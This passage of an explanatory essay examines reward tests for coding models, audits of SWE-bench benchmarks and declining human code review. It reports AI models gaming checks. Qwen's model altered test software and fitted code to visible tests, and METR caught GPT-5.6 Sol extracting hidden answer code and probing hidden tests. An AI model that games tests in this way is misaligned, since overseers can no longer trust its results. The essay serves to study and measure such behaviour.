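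The original tests inflated the reward by about 8 percentage points. But when Zhang marked new exercises with the larger test sets, the copies trained on the original tests scored only 0.2 points below the other group. The true gap is below 0.75 points with 95 per cent confidence. Both groups did better than the untrained model, so training on even the three original tests helped.

The wrong programs that earned rewards were of kinds the model already wrote before training, so training apparently taught it no new ways to pass. With Wen and colleagues' two-test reward, however, the model learned to write more convincing wrong programs, probably because passing two easy tests is weak evidence that a program solves a competition problem. Zhang's training also lasted only 400 steps, on models with no more than 1.5 billion parameters, so a larger model trained for longer might still learn to exploit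 gaps in the tests.

To find the weak tests in advance, Zhang had the untrained model write 16 solutions to each exercise and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. This count correlated closely with the reward that wrong programs later received (a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 would be perfect). A developer can therefore find weak tests with little computation, but only by comparing them with a stronger set.

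### Audits of two benchmarks

SWE-bench is a widely used benchmark for AI systems that repair software. Each problem comes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and consists of a reported fault and the project's code from before anyone fixed it. The model has to write the fix. As OpenAI explained in 2024, one set of the project's own tests checks that the fault is gone, and another checks that the fix has not broken anything else.

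OpenAI had found many of these tests too specific or even unrelated to the reported fault. It therefore had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems, which makes more than 5,000 reviews, and kept the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. These tests had received far more care than most. Even so, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems that the company re-examined:

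- In 35.5 per cent, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the fix and so rejected other correct ones.
- In 18.8 per cent, they checked for features that the description did not mention.
- The remaining 5.1 per cent had various other faults.

In one problem, a program that draws diagrams of Python code ignores the code's type hints, which are notes on what kind of value a variable holds. The tests require a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. The fourth test of the bill-splitting function has the same fault.

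The 59.4 per cent applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI audited, which it chose because its model o3 had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Problems with unfair tests are more common in such a group. That is 82 problems, or about 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. The other 362 may have faults too, but probably of a different kind. Since o3 solved them consistently, their tests accept at least one sort of answer, but some may be too lenient, which an audit of only the problems a model failed would miss.

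Overly strict tests also reward memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the problem description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of Django had introduced the parameter. All the leading models that OpenAI checked could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions word for word.

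OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, which were then reviewed in two ways. AI agents investigated them and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27 per cent of all the tasks). Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34 per cent). The true share could be higher because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

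This time the audit also looked for lenient tests. The engineers thought the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks was that an incomplete fix could pass, while the agents put this at 4.1 per cent. Leading models had passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks, leaving about 20 per cent unsolved. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests could explain many of these passes, and lucky guesses or memory could explain others.

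These audits concern benchmarks, but developers make training tasks in much the same way. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that builds Alibaba's Qwen language models, describes software that takes a finished pull request, separates the fix from its tests and restores the project to its earlier state. The software keeps the tests only if they fail before the fix and pass after it. This check confirms that the tests pass with the original fix, but not that they would accept a different correct fix or reject a wrong one.

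Some of the resulting task descriptions were only a few words long, or referred to private conversations that the model could not read. Some tests required the model to reproduce a spelling mistake. The Qwen team found far more of these poor tasks among those their model never solved, so a developer who saw only the failures might have mistaken poor tasks for difficult ones.

### Attempts to get round the tests

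A model that can run commands may find ways to pass the tests without solving the problem. The Qwen team reviewed what one of its models did on training tasks and recorded how often certain suspicious behaviours appeared. The model solved 60.0 per cent of the tasks.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Success rate of those attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to tests it could see | 30.0% | 51.6% |
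| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Altering the software that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a ready-made solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Only the last two were associated with above-average success. The others may still have helped, because a model may be more likely to try them when it is already stuck. The team had also removed some opportunities beforehand, for example by deleting later changes from the projects' histories.

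They then filtered out poor tasks and monitored the model's behaviour during training. On three versions of SWE-bench, the share of problems solved by cheating fell from 28.6 to 0.6 per cent, and the share solved honestly rose from 40.2 to 60.5 per cent. If both are shares of all the problems, the total pass rate dropped from about 69 to 61 per cent, which on its own would suggest that the changes made the model worse.

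Cheating can make a test result almost meaningless. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried in June to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions contained code that it had slipped in to reveal information about the hidden tests.

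| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest, although all three come from the same attempts by the same model. Much of the spread arises because few tasks are long enough to be informative, and excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of those tasks. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. It also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

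Tests alone could not settle which estimate to use. Somebody had to decide which strategies the tasks allowed and then identify any disallowed ones in the records of what the model did. During training, undetected cheating would earn the full reward. METR's confidentiality agreement required OpenAI to approve its post, but METR says that this did not change its conclusions.

### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

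The maintainers of a software project decide which changes to merge into the shared code, and they care about more than whether a change passes tests. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes how Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model passed the projects' own tests in 38 per cent of its attempts, give or take 19 points. METR's staff then read 15 of its changes and thought that none could be merged as it stood.

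Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. Three of the four did the main job correctly, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and most had poor documentation or formatting. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one, about a third of the time the original programmers had needed for the whole task. These are rough guesses by people who did not work on the projects.

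METR (March 2026) published a larger comparison using actual maintainers. Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes by five models and 47 fixes by human programmers that the projects had merged years before. They were not told who or what had written each one. The maintainers would have merged only 68 per cent of the human fixes, so their standards are strict or inconsistent even for accepted work. METR allowed for this by dividing the models' results by 0.68.

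After this correction, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than when judged by the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes according to the tests but only 8 minutes according to the maintainers. METR considers these horizons rough because the benchmark contains few long tasks.

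Some of the rejected changes were incorrect because they failed to fix the reported fault or broke other code. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions, which are matters of quality and partly of taste. Programmers would normally get the maintainers' comments and revise their work, but the models had only one attempt, so METR does not claim that models are incapable of satisfying maintainers. The comparison also included no models newer than 2025.

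METR's maintainers also looked at a few changes that had failed the tests. These covered 27 problems, and the tests had rejected a valid change in only one. This result is compatible with OpenAI's 59.4 per cent because the two measured different things. OpenAI counted a problem as faulty if its tests would reject correct solutions, whether or not a model had written one. METR asked whether the particular changes were valid, so its count would miss an unfair test that had rejected only bad changes. OpenAI also selected problems that a strong model kept failing, while METR's 27 came from a pilot and a later check and were not a random sample.

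Human judgement adds most on qualities that tests don't measure, such as whether code is easy to read and fits the rest of a project. But maintainers who reject a third of the fixes their own projects had accepted would also give a model noisy rewards.

### Code review under pressure

METR paid the maintainers in its study to review carefully, but reviewers at work have to keep up with however much code arrives. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

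By April 2026 the average developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. Not all of this was due to AI. The researchers' main estimate, which compares developers within the same month, is that AI increased the number by 46 per cent. They found little sign that developers had inflated the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request had grown from 35 to 61 lines.

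The number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the number of pull requests:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests in the whole company | baseline | 3.1 times as many |
| Developers who review | baseline | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

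Silent approvals, in which a person accepts a change without writing anything, stayed at about half of all pull requests. The number of pull requests had tripled, so the typical reviewer gave about twice as many silent approvals as before but didn't write more comments. Reviewers surely read some of these changes carefully, but they may hardly have read others.

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though it fell from 91 to 85 per cent. It is a poor measure of quality in any case, because the reviewers and software that decide what to merge had changed. The revert rate is more informative. This is the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, usually because it caused trouble, and it fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

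This is fairly good evidence against a sudden rise in faults that break things quickly and visibly, but it can't rule out a rise in faults that nobody has noticed. Suppose a company merges 10,000 changes a month, reverts 1 per cent of them and overlooks a security hole in another 1 per cent. If it then merges 30,000 changes a month and overlooks a hole in 2 per cent, new holes rise from 100 a month to 600, but the revert rate stays at 1 per cent. People also often repair a fault instead of reverting the change that caused it, and the researchers could match later fixes to earlier changes only roughly. They acknowledge that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain.

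The company is an unusually favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, but reviewing has declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those that did. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36 per cent as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as they had on pull requests in early 2024, and 46 per cent as many on other changes.

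Other projects have moved towards more review. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of AI agents' pull requests that projects merged without review fell from over 50 per cent to about 12 per cent by February 2026, compared with about 14 per cent for human pull requests. Projects that skipped some reviews merged 69 per cent of the agents' changes to tests without review, but only 25 per cent of the agents' bug fixes. Skipping review of tests saves effort on changes that seem harmless, since a bad test does not crash anything. But if people rely on tests to catch errors in code they no longer read, the tests need more attention than the rest of the code.

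### Where people still rate

*The Verification Horizon* describes in unusual detail how one developer, the Qwen team, divides the work between tests, AI judges and people. For repairs to existing software, the team uses tests. For websites, where appearance and behaviour both matter, it uses AI judges with written criteria, including one that operates the site in a browser. For long projects, an AI agent inspects the finished code and runs its own checks, because no set of tests written in advance covers everything.

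Human annotators labelled a sample of training tasks by whether the instructions were clear and whether the tests used to score the model matched them. The team used these labels to check an AI judge, which then filtered a much larger collection. The version of the judge that was best at assessing whether tests matched instructions scored 81 on that question and 91 on clarity, on a common accuracy measure where 100 is perfect. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on SWE-bench Pro and on a benchmark of several programming languages, but not on SWE-bench Verified. The gain on SWE-bench Pro is hard to interpret because of the faults OpenAI found in that benchmark.

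Rating tests is difficult. To approve a test, a person has to imagine correct programs that it would reject and wrong programs that it would accept. Three experienced engineers read each problem when selecting them for SWE-bench Verified, yet the benchmark still included at least 82 faulty problems.

People also contribute as users. The Qwen team train on what users write to a coding agent and how they behave while using it. They call users the most faithful source of judgements because users know what they wanted. Training on this feedback improved results on five internal benchmarks, in one case by 13.3 percentage points, though nobody outside the company can check these results.

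User feedback is closer than tests are to RLHF as Christiano and colleagues conceived it, and it has the same weakness. Users notice when a program does the wrong thing in front of them. They are less likely to complain about a security hole, or about a cent that disappears from one bill in three. If their reactions include approvals as hurried as some at the company He and colleagues studied, the feedback will also reflect what busy people let pass.

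Based on experience with their own models, the Qwen team expect any fixed reward to stop working as models improve, and they want developers to keep rebuilding their checks. Other developers may divide the work between tests and raters differently. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialist raters in 2025, but that does not show how much of the rating concerned code.
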